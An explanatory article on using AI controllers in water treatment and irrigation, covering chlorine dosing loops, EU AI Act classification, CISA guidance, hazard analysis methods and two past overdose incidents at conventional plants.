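# AI control of water and soil systems: safety assurance, detection of unauthorised actions, and unattended operation

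## How water and soil systems are controlled, and where AI comes in

In AI control of water and soil systems, software with a learned model sets chemical doses, pump speeds or how long valves stay open. These systems treat drinking water and sewage, or irrigate and drain farmland. Nearly all of them already run automatically on small industrial computers that follow fixed rules, while people monitor them from a control room or a laptop. Learned models are a newer addition, often at sites that aren't staffed around the clock. Their mistakes can affect people through tap water, rivers and crops, so operators need a way to show that the AI system is safe before handing it control, and a way to notice when it stops being safe.

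Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, and a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, makes the correction, which changes the process, and the sensor measures again.

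### One chlorine loop

In an imaginary example with round figures, a small works doses chlorine into 100 cubic metres of water an hour. Organic matter and other compounds in the water react with some of the chlorine and use it up. The chlorine that remains free is called the residual. According to NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, part of the Australian health research council's drinking-water guidelines, the residual, not the dose, determines how well the chlorine disinfects.

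The operators want a chlorine residual of 1 milligram per litre (mg/L). That target is the setpoint, the value the controller is meant to hold. If the water uses up 0.5 mg/L, the pump has to add 1.5 mg/L. One milligram per litre equals one gram per cubic metre, so at a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, the pump has to deliver 100 × 1.5 = 150 grams of chlorine an hour.

The simplest arrangement, called open-loop control, is to set the pump to 150 grams an hour and leave it there. Washington State (2023) advises small water systems that a fixed injection rate is acceptable where the flow is fairly constant, but a variable one is preferable where it fluctuates. If the flow at the example works rises to 120 cubic metres an hour and the pump setting stays the same, the dose drops to 1.25 mg/L and the residual to 0.75 mg/L.

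A flow meter fixes that particular problem. The controller multiplies the flow by the dose and takes the pump straight to 180 grams an hour, before the residual has had time to fall. This is feed-forward control. It does nothing about a change in the water itself, though. After heavy rain the river may carry more organic matter, and the water may use up 0.8 mg/L where it used 0.5. Only a chlorine analyser downstream of the pump will pick that up, and correcting the dose from its reading is feedback control. Put together:

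pump rate (g/h) = flow (m³/h) × (base dose + trim) (g/m³)

trim = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measured residual. The trim depends on the current error (weighted by Kp), the accumulated error (Ki) and how fast the error is changing (Kd). An engineer picks the three constants when tuning the loop. Taumata Arowai's *Monitoring, water treatment and drinking-water*, guidance from New Zealand's water regulator, calls this 3-term control; most engineers call it PID, for proportional, integral and derivative.

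The arithmetic usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment by fixed logic. The analyser typically sends its reading to the PLC as an electrical current between 4 and 20 milliamps. On an analyser with a range of 0 to 5 mg/L, a chlorine residual of 1 mg/L arrives as 7.2 milliamps. A reading of zero arrives as 4 milliamps, which distinguishes water without chlorine from a cut wire, which carries no current.

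Even a loop this simple, with no AI in it, can go wrong, usually because of delay. Tom DeFreitas, who programs such systems, told Best in *Chlorine Pacing for Water Treatment Plants*, an online forum thread, that there is often significant dead time between a change of dose and its arrival at the analyser, and that the loop has to allow for it. Suppose the delay is ten minutes, the residual has fallen to 0.7 mg/L, and a badly tuned controller adds the missing 0.3 mg/L once a minute. By the time the first correction shows up in the reading, the controller has done this ten times and the dose is 4.5 mg/L. The residual goes on to peak at about 3.7 mg/L, and the controller then cuts the dose too far in the same way. Engineers call this swing hunting, and Taumata Arowai warns that it can grow until tanks overflow or equipment fails.

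The loop also depends completely on its analyser. Sensors get dirty and their readings drift, so staff check them against solutions of known strength. In Taumata Arowai's worked example, an analyser tested on a 0.40 mg/L standard is acceptable if it reads 0.38 or 0.42 and needs resetting if it reads 0.36 or 0.44. Larger plants fit two identical instruments and raise an alarm when their readings disagree, or fit three and keep operating on the two that agree.

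### From the pump to the office

A PLC runs without minute-to-minute attention, but someone has to choose the setpoint and deal with unexpected events. Operators do this through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets them monitor and control a plant, often remotely. A SCADA server polls its field sites at regular intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example), displays the readings, raises alarms and sends new setpoints to the PLCs. The control logic normally stays in the PLC, so if the radio link to the works fails, dosing can continue at the last setpoint, but operators can't monitor it remotely.

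Measurements and commands also go into the historian, a database that stores them over time. Operators use it to check, for instance, how last winter's storms affected the filters. It is also the obvious source of training data for a learned model, so the model learns from any faulty readings from drifting sensors and any unusual weeks in the record.

Remote operation is older than AI in this industry. Taumata Arowai's 2019 chapter describes operators connecting from a laptop to switch equipment on and off and change setpoints, which sometimes saves them a drive to the site. Operators still have to judge what an alarm means and do physical work such as cleaning the analyser, changing the strength of the chlorine solution and taking a sample by hand when the readings look wrong.

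Engineers commonly sort this equipment into layers using the Purdue model, which runs from level 0, the equipment touching the water, to level 5, the corporate network. The table adds the AI uses given in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. CISA treats levels 4 and 5 together.

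| Level | What sits there | At the chlorine works | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Analyser, flow meter, dosing pump | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA screens and alarms | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
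| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Purchasing, reporting, head office | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of exported data |

Most entries in the last column are forecasts, warnings or advice. A model that chooses the chlorine setpoint itself would usually run at level 2 or 3 and write the setpoint to level 1. Most of the safety questions begin with that write command.

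Soil systems work in much the same way. Moisture sensors buried at one or more depths replace the chlorine analyser, and the setpoint is a band of soil moisture that suits the crop. Below the band, the controller opens irrigation valves and starts a pump; above it, the valves stay shut. An injector may add dissolved fertiliser to the irrigation water in proportion to the flow, with the nitrogen dose calculated in the same way as the chlorine dose. On low or heavy land, drainage pumps lift water out of ditches or buried pipes once it rises past a set level. The big difference is that a chlorine residual responds within minutes, whereas water may take hours or days to move down through soil. Each probe also measures only a few handfuls of earth in a field of several hectares.

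### What the AI does, and how much it may do

From here on, "AI controller" means a system with a learned model that chooses setpoints or equipment commands. Many AI systems in water plants do neither, so it helps to consider what a system computes separately from what it is allowed to change.

Predictive models use data to estimate things such as tomorrow's demand, how much chlorine the incoming water will use up, or the likelihood that a pump bearing will fail this month. A predictive model becomes part of control only when other software acts on its estimate, for example by raising the base dose whenever the model forecasts dirty water.

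A reinforcement-learning controller tries an action, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards actions that score well. At the chlorine works, the score might reward a residual close to 1 mg/L and subtract points for chemical used. The designer decides what counts towards the score, and the controller does not learn to consider anything the designer left out.

Developers cannot safely train controllers by trial and error on live drinking water, so they train them in simulation. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), a company laboratory's account of its own research, describes one example. The laboratory trained a neural network to imitate a slow, detailed simulator of a pipe network, then used the neural network to score controllers produced by evolutionary search, a relative of reinforcement learning in which the better-scoring candidates supply the next generation. The criteria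 were keeping chlorine within safety bounds, evenness across the pipe network, cost and smoothness of injection. The laboratory reports better trade-offs than a standard reinforcement-learning method achieved, but it made the comparison entirely in simulation. The scores are only as reliable as the simulator and the neural network that imitates it.

Language-model agents are the newest form of AI in this field. A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to query the historian, open a work order or, if someone has connected that function, write a setpoint. Suppliers have begun to pitch agents to utilities. Xylem Vue, in Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, presents systems built from agents as autonomous coordinators that operators can customise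 and that define which critical decisions need human validation. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same question can get different answers. Models also make things up. For these reasons, CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

Any of these systems can be given more or less authority. At the lowest level, the software only advises and a person decides. For example, the dosing tool described in WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* lets operators try out a chemical dose on a model before changing anything. Advice is safer than control only while the operator can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. CISA lists the ways operators lose that ability: they come to rely on the system, miss problems it fails to detect,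 and lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

An AI controller with authority to change setpoints within bounds writes the target itself. At the chlorine works, it might choose any residual between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L, while the PLC keeps measuring the residual and adjusting the dose as before. A poor choice within that range does little harm, provided the PLC enforces the range and the analyser reads accurately.

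Direct command of equipment removes that protection. The model sets the pump speed, and the PLC only passes it along. The model has to handle the ten-minute delay, the change in flow and the dirty analyser by itself, and unless a separate safeguard stops an error, only the pump's physical capacity limits it. CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, for reasons of both safety and response time.

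What a system can control matters more for safety than how sophisticated it is. A language-model agent that can only draft a note to the operator is less dangerous than a simple forecasting model whose output directly controls a pump. Vendors do not always make clear what their software can control, so a buyer should ask which values it can write and to which devices.

### Why a learned controller is harder to vouch for

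PLC programmers often write in ladder logic, where each line, or rung, pairs a condition with an action. One rung at the chlorine works might stop the dosing pump whenever the flow meter reads zero. An inspector can read that rung, consider what happens if the meter sticks, test it with the flow on and off, and approve it. Unless somebody edits the program, the rung will do the same thing in five years. Even the PID trim, whose output depends on past errors, keeps the same formula and the same three constants.

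Readable logic can still be wrong, as in the hunting loop above, and a large plant may have too many rungs for any one person to keep in mind. But when something goes wrong, an engineer can trace the output back to the line that produced it.

A neural network has no such line. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights that training adjusted together, and none of them corresponds to "stop if the flow is zero". An assessor can feed it inputs and watch the outputs, but good results on a thousand tested conditions do not establish what it will do on the next one. CISA counts this lack of explainability among the risks of AI in OT because it slows fault diagnosis and makes proper audit difficult.

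Change over time is a separate difficulty. If the operator freezes the weights after training, the controller stays the same while the plant changes, for example because the source water shifts or someone replaces a pump. The model then becomes less accurate because it meets conditions absent from its training data, which engineers call drift. If the controller goes on learning in service, the software itself changes. *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, in Water Online, advertises a product of this kind, a layer of continual learning that works alongside a plant's existing controls. Continual learning may well reduce drift, but it also means that the controller running in October differs slightly from the one tested in June. The June test certificate still covers it only if something else limits how far the two versions can diverge. RLCore's claims, like those of Xylem Vue and Usalco, come from supplier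 publicity and are not measurements of AI in live control.

### Where harm can start

The most obvious fault in an AI controller is a wrong command, such as one for too much or too little chlorine. Too little is the more urgent danger. NHMRC warns that even short periods of poor chlorination can be a serious risk to public health. At a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, a ten-minute lapse lets through nearly 17,000 litres of poorly disinfected water.

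An inaccurate sensor can do the same damage even when every command is correct. If the analyser reads 0.5 mg/L too high, the loop will hold the displayed value at 1.0 mg/L while the water is at 0.5. NAWI's *Advanced Process Controls*, a plan for a three-year US research project on autonomous treatment that began in 2022, identifies process components and sensors as the most sensitive part of any automation strategy. The same project set out to test whether learning and adaptive control could give plants the reliability they now get from duplicate equipment. That would save money, but many plants also use duplicate instruments to detect a faulty analyser, and a model that reads only one analyser has no second reading to compare.

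Remote access can save an operator a drive at night, but it can also let in anyone who steals the operator's password. AI adds other vulnerabilities, such as tampering with training data, or prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction.

Finally, there may be no operator present, in which case any of the other faults will last longer. NHMRC calls for someone to monitor chlorination alarms 24 hours a day, but many small plants fall far short of that. Anuj Arora, who has a commercial interest as the founder of a wastewater company, writes in Hindustan Times' *Automating wastewater treatment* that thousands of plants run without sophisticated supervision, and that people may learn of a failing process from the smell, a complaint or a laboratory report days after the failure began.

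## Which laws and official guidance apply

Most of the law that governs an AI controller at a waterworks does not mention AI. A water company has to supply safe water and keep its control systems secure whether the chlorine setpoint comes from a person, a PLC or a neural network. The European Union has also passed a law on AI, which will apply to some water controllers from the end of 2027. Official guidance is not binding, but an operator who ignored it would have to explain why after an accident.

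Britain's NIS Regulations 2018 are a good example of the older kind of law. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Implementation Guidance for the Network and Information Systems NIS Regulations 2018* (2025) explains the binding duties they place on operators of essential services, which include the larger water companies. The duties cover any OT or IT that is integral to producing and supplying wholesome drinking water. That includes a model that writes the chlorine setpoint and, most likely, a rented server that runs it. The company has to protect both, whether or not the software counts as AI.

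### What the EU AI Act counts as a safety component

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in, among other things, "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity".

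An AI system at a waterworks is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, redefined that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety matters such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

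The exception matters because the supplier decides a product's purpose. If purpose were the only test, a supplier could describe a dosing controller as a tool for saving chemicals and it would escape the rules. That description would not change what happens when the controller fails.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is writing guidelines on how to apply these terms. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Parts of the draft may change because it dates from May, before the July definition.

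Under the draft, the Commission would apply the Annex III entry only to operators formally designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The example works treats 2,400 cubic metres a day, enough for a town of perhaps 12,000 to 16,000 people. Its AI controller may be high-risk if a large, designated regional company owns the works, but the same controller would fall outside the entry if the town runs the works itself and has no designation. The condition would therefore exempt many of the small utilities that can least afford night staff. A court could reject the Commission's reading, because the water part of the Annex III entry contains no such condition.

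### Three controllers, one definition

Suppose the AI controller at the example works commands the dosing pump directly. If it wrongly halves the dose to 0.75 mg/L, the water uses up 0.5 mg/L and leaves a residual of 0.25 mg/L. If it stops the pump, 100 cubic metres of water leave the works every hour without chlorine. People could fall ill, so this controller is a safety component under the failure test.

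A supplier's lawyer could argue that a controller that doses chlorine is ordinary process equipment, and that the safety component is the separate alarm or shut-off. *Recital 55*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the public but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A waterworks needs something to dose the chlorine, so on this reading the controller would fall outside that description. Some of the draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page tend to support this reading. One is a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, which the Commission compares to an emergency button because the bridge can operate without it.

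The failure test seems to be the stronger argument because it is newer and is in the body of the Act, whereas a preamble only helps to interpret the rest. But none of the Commission's examples involves chemical dosing, and no court has had to decide between the arguments because the duties do not apply yet.

The answer may also depend on the design. If the PLC keeps the setpoint between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L, the water stays disinfected even at the model's worst setting. The Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. The comparison is not exact, because that tool only makes predictions, but an operator with a bounded controller still has a reasonable case for exemption if it can prove that the PLC's limits hold whatever the AI outputs.

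The exemption for performance optimisation covers a pump-energy optimiser, which runs pumps when electricity is cheap, as long as its failure cannot hurt anyone. But if the optimiser lets a storage tank run down while waiting for the night tariff, pressure in the pipes can fall, and low pressure can draw dirty groundwater in through leaks. A fixed rule in the PLC that starts the pumps at a set tank level, regardless of the optimiser's schedule, removes most of that danger and keeps the system exempt. Without such a rule, the optimiser is probably a safety component too.

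The irrigation controller is the easiest of the three to classify. A farmer who pumps well water onto his own field probably falls outside the Annex III entry, because he supplies no one else and both of the Commission's water examples concern drinking water. An irrigation company that delivers canal water to hundreds of farms is harder to classify, because the entry does not specify drinking water. On the Commission's reading, though, the company would still have to be designated a critical entity for the entry to apply. Controllers built into farm machines may come under machinery law instead.

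The entry lists water, gas, heating and electricity, but not wastewater. The Commission includes a system that predicts sewer overflows, but only where the overflow affects drinking water. An AI controller for the air blowers at a sewage works therefore seems to fall outside the entry, even if its failure would send partly treated sewage into a river where people swim.

The Commission's draft is least clear about systems that only monitor. It lists anomaly detection in electricity grids as high-risk where it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but as not high-risk where a human operator checks the result. A water company with an anomaly detector on its chlorine line could cite either example.

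### The duties, and when they start

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it. A utility that builds its own controller is both. The articles below date from 2024, and the 2026 amendments did not change them.

| Duty | Who carries it | What the Act requires | What it could mean at the chlorine works |
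|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks, including from misuse; reduce them; test against measures chosen in advance; repeat throughout the system's life | Work out what happens if the analyser reads 0.5 mg/L too high, and test for it |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | Record each setpoint with its time and the readings behind it |
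| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it; deployer assigns the people | Trained people with authority can understand the system, override it and stop it safely | An operator can switch dosing back to the PLC's ordinary loop |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Each, for the logs it controls | Keep logs for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | Agree in the contract who holds the logs and for how long |

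An operator who keeps records for only the legal minimum of six months will have deleted the records of one winter's storms before the next winter, and an investigator would most want those for comparison.

Human oversight must fit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, but the duty does not require anyone to approve each setpoint or be on site. The Act does not specify to what extent an operator who is asleep at home but reachable by phone can oversee a controller whose errors reach the pipes in ten minutes.

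An outside inspector will not necessarily check any of this before the controller starts operating. The European Union's amending regulation notes that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an independent assessment body. For water, the provider assesses its own system. A utility that wants an independent assessment has to write it into the contract and pay for it.

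A utility can also become a provider unintentionally, for example by connecting a general-purpose language-model agent to the function that writes the chlorine setpoint. This may give the agent a new, high-risk purpose, in which case the provider's duties pass to the utility. The original developer normally has to help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The developer does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one, so it is worth reading the developer's terms before making such a connection.

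The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. As of October 2026, no water operator has had to meet these duties, so there is no record of how well they work on AI in live control.

A controller already in service on the start date stays outside the Act until someone significantly changes its design. So do further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a dosing controller in November 2027 could therefore still be selling that model in 2030 with no new duties. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may apply to many town-owned waterworks. The amending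 regulation gives no test for when a controller's accumulated learning in service amounts to a significant change in design.

### Advice from nine agencies

The most detailed official advice on AI in OT is the guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. Agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK signed it. It creates no legal duties, and the agencies describe every action under it as voluntary. But it applies to any AI in OT, so it covers the small works and the sewage plant that the EU AI Act may leave out.

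The agencies advise operators to start by asking whether they need AI and looking for an established method. At the example works, flow-paced dosing with a PID trim already holds the residual near 1 mg/L, so an AI controller would have to improve on that by a stated amount. The guidance includes a fictional example in which a buyer assesses software that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. The buyer wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and also sets requirements for data security and a low rate of false alarms. Setting such targets before the purchase makes it harder to call a disappointing system a success.

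The agencies want supplier contracts to describe a product's AI features explicitly, including where the models run, and to let the operator switch those features off. Suppliers should also tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, which matters at a remote site with one radio link.

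The agencies advise caution about AI control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, but they do not ban it or give a numerical limit. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or a second sensor gives a different reading. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. This warning applies directly to an agent that can write the chlorine setpoint, since choosing the setpoint is a safety decision.

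They also recommend that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a fall in performance or safety below an agreed level, but they give no numbers. An illustrative rule for the example works might return dosing to the PLC if the residual stays outside 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L for five minutes, or if the AI controller sends no valid setpoint for two minutes. Because the PLC can apply such a rule by itself, the rule is more useful at night than a human in the loop who is 40 kilometres away.

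Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs, and identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. If the AI writes setpoints through an operator's account, the log will show its decisions as the operator's, and an investigator may spend days investigating the operator instead of the AI.

To keep attackers out, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data outwards and the AI has no permanent way back in. That suits a model that forecasts or recommends, but a controller that writes setpoints has to send commands into the plant. The operator can run the model on a computer inside the OT network, or pass its commands through an intermediary that accepts only the chlorine setpoint.

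The agencies write that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The three AI standards documents they list all concern cyber security, so an operator could follow them closely and still have a controller that underdoses chlorine. The older functional-safety standards for industrial equipment fill part of this gap. The guidance gives the agencies' judgement and presents no results from live plants.

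### United States federal law

In the US, drinking water is regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Under this law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires that when a plant treats river or lake water, the chlorine residual in the water entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. The halved dose in the example above leaves a residual of 0.25 mg/L, which would satisfy this rule, although a separate rule requires enough disinfection to kill or inactivate germs. The upper limit for chlorine is a yearly average of 4 mg/L, so a controller could overdose badly for an afternoon without breaking it. These legal limits are therefore far too loose to use directly as limits for an AI controller.

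A 2018 amendment requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their facilities, including their computers and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must review both every five years. An AI controller belongs in that assessment as a new automated system, though Congress wrote the requirement without learned models in mind and set no test for them.

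More recent federal documents are advisory. CISA's April 2026 guide covers zero trust in OT, under which no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network. For an AI controller, that would mean checking its identity and permission each time it tries to write a setpoint. The nine agencies recommend NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, and NIST can publish profiles that adapt it to sectors such as critical infrastructure. Neither CISA nor NIST regulates drinking water, so their guides and profiles become binding only if a regulator adopts them or a contract requires them.

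Under the federal requirements described here, the water must meet standards and the utility must consider its own risks, but no one has to approve a learned controller before it starts dosing. Any such approval falls to the states, which review treatment plant designs and have their own rules on running a plant without staff.

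## Finding the hazards and setting safe limits

Where nobody has to approve a learned controller, the operator has to work out what it could do wrong and where its limits should be. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis. The water safety plan, HAZOP and STPA are three methods that suit the example works. They overlap, and a small works does not need all three in full.

### The water safety plan

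A water safety plan identifies what could make water unsafe at each step from the river to the tap. The World Health Organization (WHO) promotes the approach, and its *Water safety plan manual* gives suppliers examples from poor and rich countries. *Water Safety Plans* (2022), a chapter of WHO's drinking-water guidelines, traces part of the method to the food industry, including the idea of a critical control point, a step where losing control would let a hazard reach the consumer. A dairy has one at the pasteuriser, and the example waterworks has one at the chlorine pump.

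Water Research Australia's *Good Practice Guide to the Operation of Drinking Water Supply Systems* (2015) calls for a target, a critical limit, monitoring, a written corrective action and trained staff for each critical control point. The target is where the process should normally run, and the water may be unsafe if the process goes beyond the critical limit. Both have to be values that an instrument can measure continuously, so neither can be a germ count, because no online instrument detects germs. A laboratory test for the gut bacterium E. coli takes about 18 hours, and in that time the example works sends out 1,800 cubic metres of water.

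The critical limit for chlorine depends on time as well as concentration. Water Research Australia bases disinfection on Ct, the chlorine residual (C) multiplied by the contact time (t), which is how long the chlorine has to work before anyone drinks the water. The Ct that a works needs varies with temperature and acidity. Suppose the example works needs 15 mg·min/L, and the water takes 30 minutes to get from the dosing point to the first house:

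minimum residual = 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5 mg/L

At a flow of 120 cubic metres an hour, the water gets there in 25 minutes and the minimum rises to 0.6 mg/L. The works can therefore use 0.6 mg/L as its lower critical limit for any flow up to that rate. The US federal minimum of 0.2 mg/L would give a Ct of only 5 or 6 here.

A water safety plan is worth its cost for any public supply, with or without AI. It also identifies hazards that the chlorine loop cannot control. For example, chlorine does not kill the parasite Cryptosporidium, so a treatment works that draws on a river with cattle upstream needs another critical control point at its filters, however well the AI controller maintains the chlorine residual. The plan is less useful for identifying how a controller might come to break a limit.

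### HAZOP and the dosing arithmetic

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) came out of the chemical industry in the 1960s. A small team, including someone who runs the plant, goes through the drawings one pipe at a time. The team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what should be happening in that pipe. For "more flow" in the chlorine line, they ask how it could happen, how bad it could get and what would stop it.

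How bad it could get is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the works doses sodium hypochlorite solution containing 120 grams of chlorine per litre:

dose (mg/L) = pump rate (L/h) × solution strength (g/L) ÷ water flow (m³/h)

At the full flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 1 mg/L takes 100 grams of chlorine an hour, or 0.83 litres of solution. The normal dose of 1.5 mg/L takes 1.25 litres an hour. If the pump can deliver 10 litres an hour, running it at full speed raises the dose to 12 mg/L. Capping the pump at 3.3 litres an hour keeps the dose below 4 mg/L at that flow, whether the command comes from a software fault, an operator's mistake or an intruder.

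The cap gives much less protection when the flow drops. If the flow falls to 10 cubic metres an hour while the pump keeps its rate, the dose rises tenfold, from the normal 1.5 mg/L to 15 mg/L. A pump running at its cap of 3.3 litres an hour would deliver nearly 40 mg/L. So the works needs a second limit that falls with the flow. Allowing at most 0.033 litres of solution per cubic metre of water keeps the dose below 4 mg/L at any flow, as long as the flow meter is accurate.

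A HAZOP of the dosing line might include these entries:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More chlorine | Controller drives the uncapped pump to full speed | Dose of 12 mg/L |
| No chlorine | Empty tank, or air in the pump | Residual falls to zero |
| Less water, same pump rate | Flow drops to 10 m³/h but the meter sticks at 100 | Dose of 15 mg/L |
| No water, pump still running | Pump left in manual mode | Strong solution collects in the pipe and may spread into the supply |
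| Weaker solution | Hypochlorite has decayed from 120 to 90 g/L | Residual of about 0.63 mg/L until the trim corrects it |
| Something other than chlorine | Driver fills the tank with acid | Toxic chlorine gas at the works |

A HAZOP of a single dosing line might take a day, and is worth repeating whenever the works changes a pump, a chemical or the software that can control them. HAZOP is less useful for explaining why software would give a bad command. The team can write "AI error" in the cause column, but that doesn't tell them what to fix.

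### STPA and the right action at the wrong time

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with commands rather than physical equipment such as pipes. It assumes that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, for instance because a controller acted on outdated information about the plant. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide for people starting to use the method on real projects. Thomas (2019) sets out the method's four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that could lead to them.

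At the example works, the loss is people falling ill, and the hazard is water leaving the works with a chlorine residual below 0.6 or above 4 mg/L. The control structure is a diagram of who can command what. The AI controller sends a setpoint to the PLC, the PLC sends a rate to the pump, and the analyser reports the result. An operator can override the setpoint through SCADA, and a maintenance worker can switch the pump to manual at the panel.

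Thomas (2013) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give one that is unsafe, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it too long. Whether a command is unsafe usually depends on conditions. For example, raising the chlorine dose is routine but becomes hazardous when no water is flowing.

Suppose a heavy storm doubles the chlorine that the water uses up, from 0.5 to 1 mg/L, so the dose should rise from 1.5 to 2 mg/L. If the AI controller raises the dose half an hour late, 50 cubic metres of water will have left with a residual of 0.5 mg/L, below the critical limit. The residual will also fall too low if the controller returns to 1.5 mg/L while dirty water is still arriving. An inspector who checked only the size of each dose would miss both errors, because every dose was right for some moment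 that day.

The last step is to identify what could cause an unsafe action such as the late dose. The causes listed in Thomas (2017) include a wrong model of the process, inadequate sensors, delayed feedback, conflicting commands from another controller and changes over time. The dose might be late because the model learned the river water's travel time to the works before someone fitted a faster intake pump. The remedy would be for someone to recheck the model after any such change, and HAZOP would be less likely to reveal the need for this.

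STPA takes more time because each extra controller adds scenarios. A full analysis is worth doing when an AI controller drives the pump directly, or when several people and programs can command the same equipment. For a controller that can only move the setpoint between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L, a table of unsafe actions for that one command may be enough.

### Two overdoses without AI

The best evidence on chemical overdosing comes from conventional plants. In April 2007, residents of Spencer, Massachusetts, received water with far too much sodium hydroxide, or lye, which waterworks add to make water less corrosive. *Descriptions of Selected Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, does not name the town but describes an outbreak with the same state, month and chemical. After routine maintenance, workers left the treatment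 lines on a manual setting, and the overdosing continued overnight. An alarm sounded at the plant, which had no automatic way to notify off-site staff.

Residents began calling around 6:30 a.m. to report burning and rashes after showering, according to WBUR's *Spencer Water Contaminated* (2007). Staff found and corrected the fault early that morning. CDC estimates that 145 people suffered chemical burns, and UPI (2007) reported that at least 93 were hospitalised.

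The state regulator evidently expected the pattern to recur. MassDEP's *Emergency Report Form 1* (2008), a sample for utilities to copy, describes an invented accident in which an operator leaves a lye pump in manual mode. When the town's storage tank fills, the water pumps stop but the lye pump keeps running. The alarm works, but the device that should phone the operator is not connected. The listed remedies are to test alarms and controls every quarter and install controls that make it impossible to leave a pump in manual mode.

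The accident in Sandy, Utah, lasted longer. The city added fluoride at a well that had not supplied water for more than a year. *Investigation Report* (Cooper and Wikstrom, 2019), written by lawyers the city hired to investigate, cites an internal email saying that the fluoride pump "got left in hand", meaning manual, when workers replaced the well's PLC on 19 December 2018. Seven weeks later, at about 6 pm on 5 February 2019, the pump began feeding fluoride into the system with no water coming from the well.

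City officials first blamed a power cut. *New report investigates causes, response to Sandy over-fluoridation incident last year* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2020) summarises a later engineering review, which found that the causes were the manual setting and a faulty safety flow switch. Clearing a communication alarm at the well house also cleared the flow-switch alarm, and the pump started.

Cooper and Wikstrom's account describes several missed chances to notice that the fluoride pump was running. SCADA recorded the weight of the fluoride tank, which later showed when the pump had started, but it had no alarm to alert staff. A snowstorm kept staff from making the daily visit on 6 February. That afternoon a resident complained of bad-tasting water, and an employee suggested that a water softener might be the cause. The next morning, as complaints came in, an operator checked SCADA and confirmed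 that the well was off, but the display did not cover the fluoride pump.

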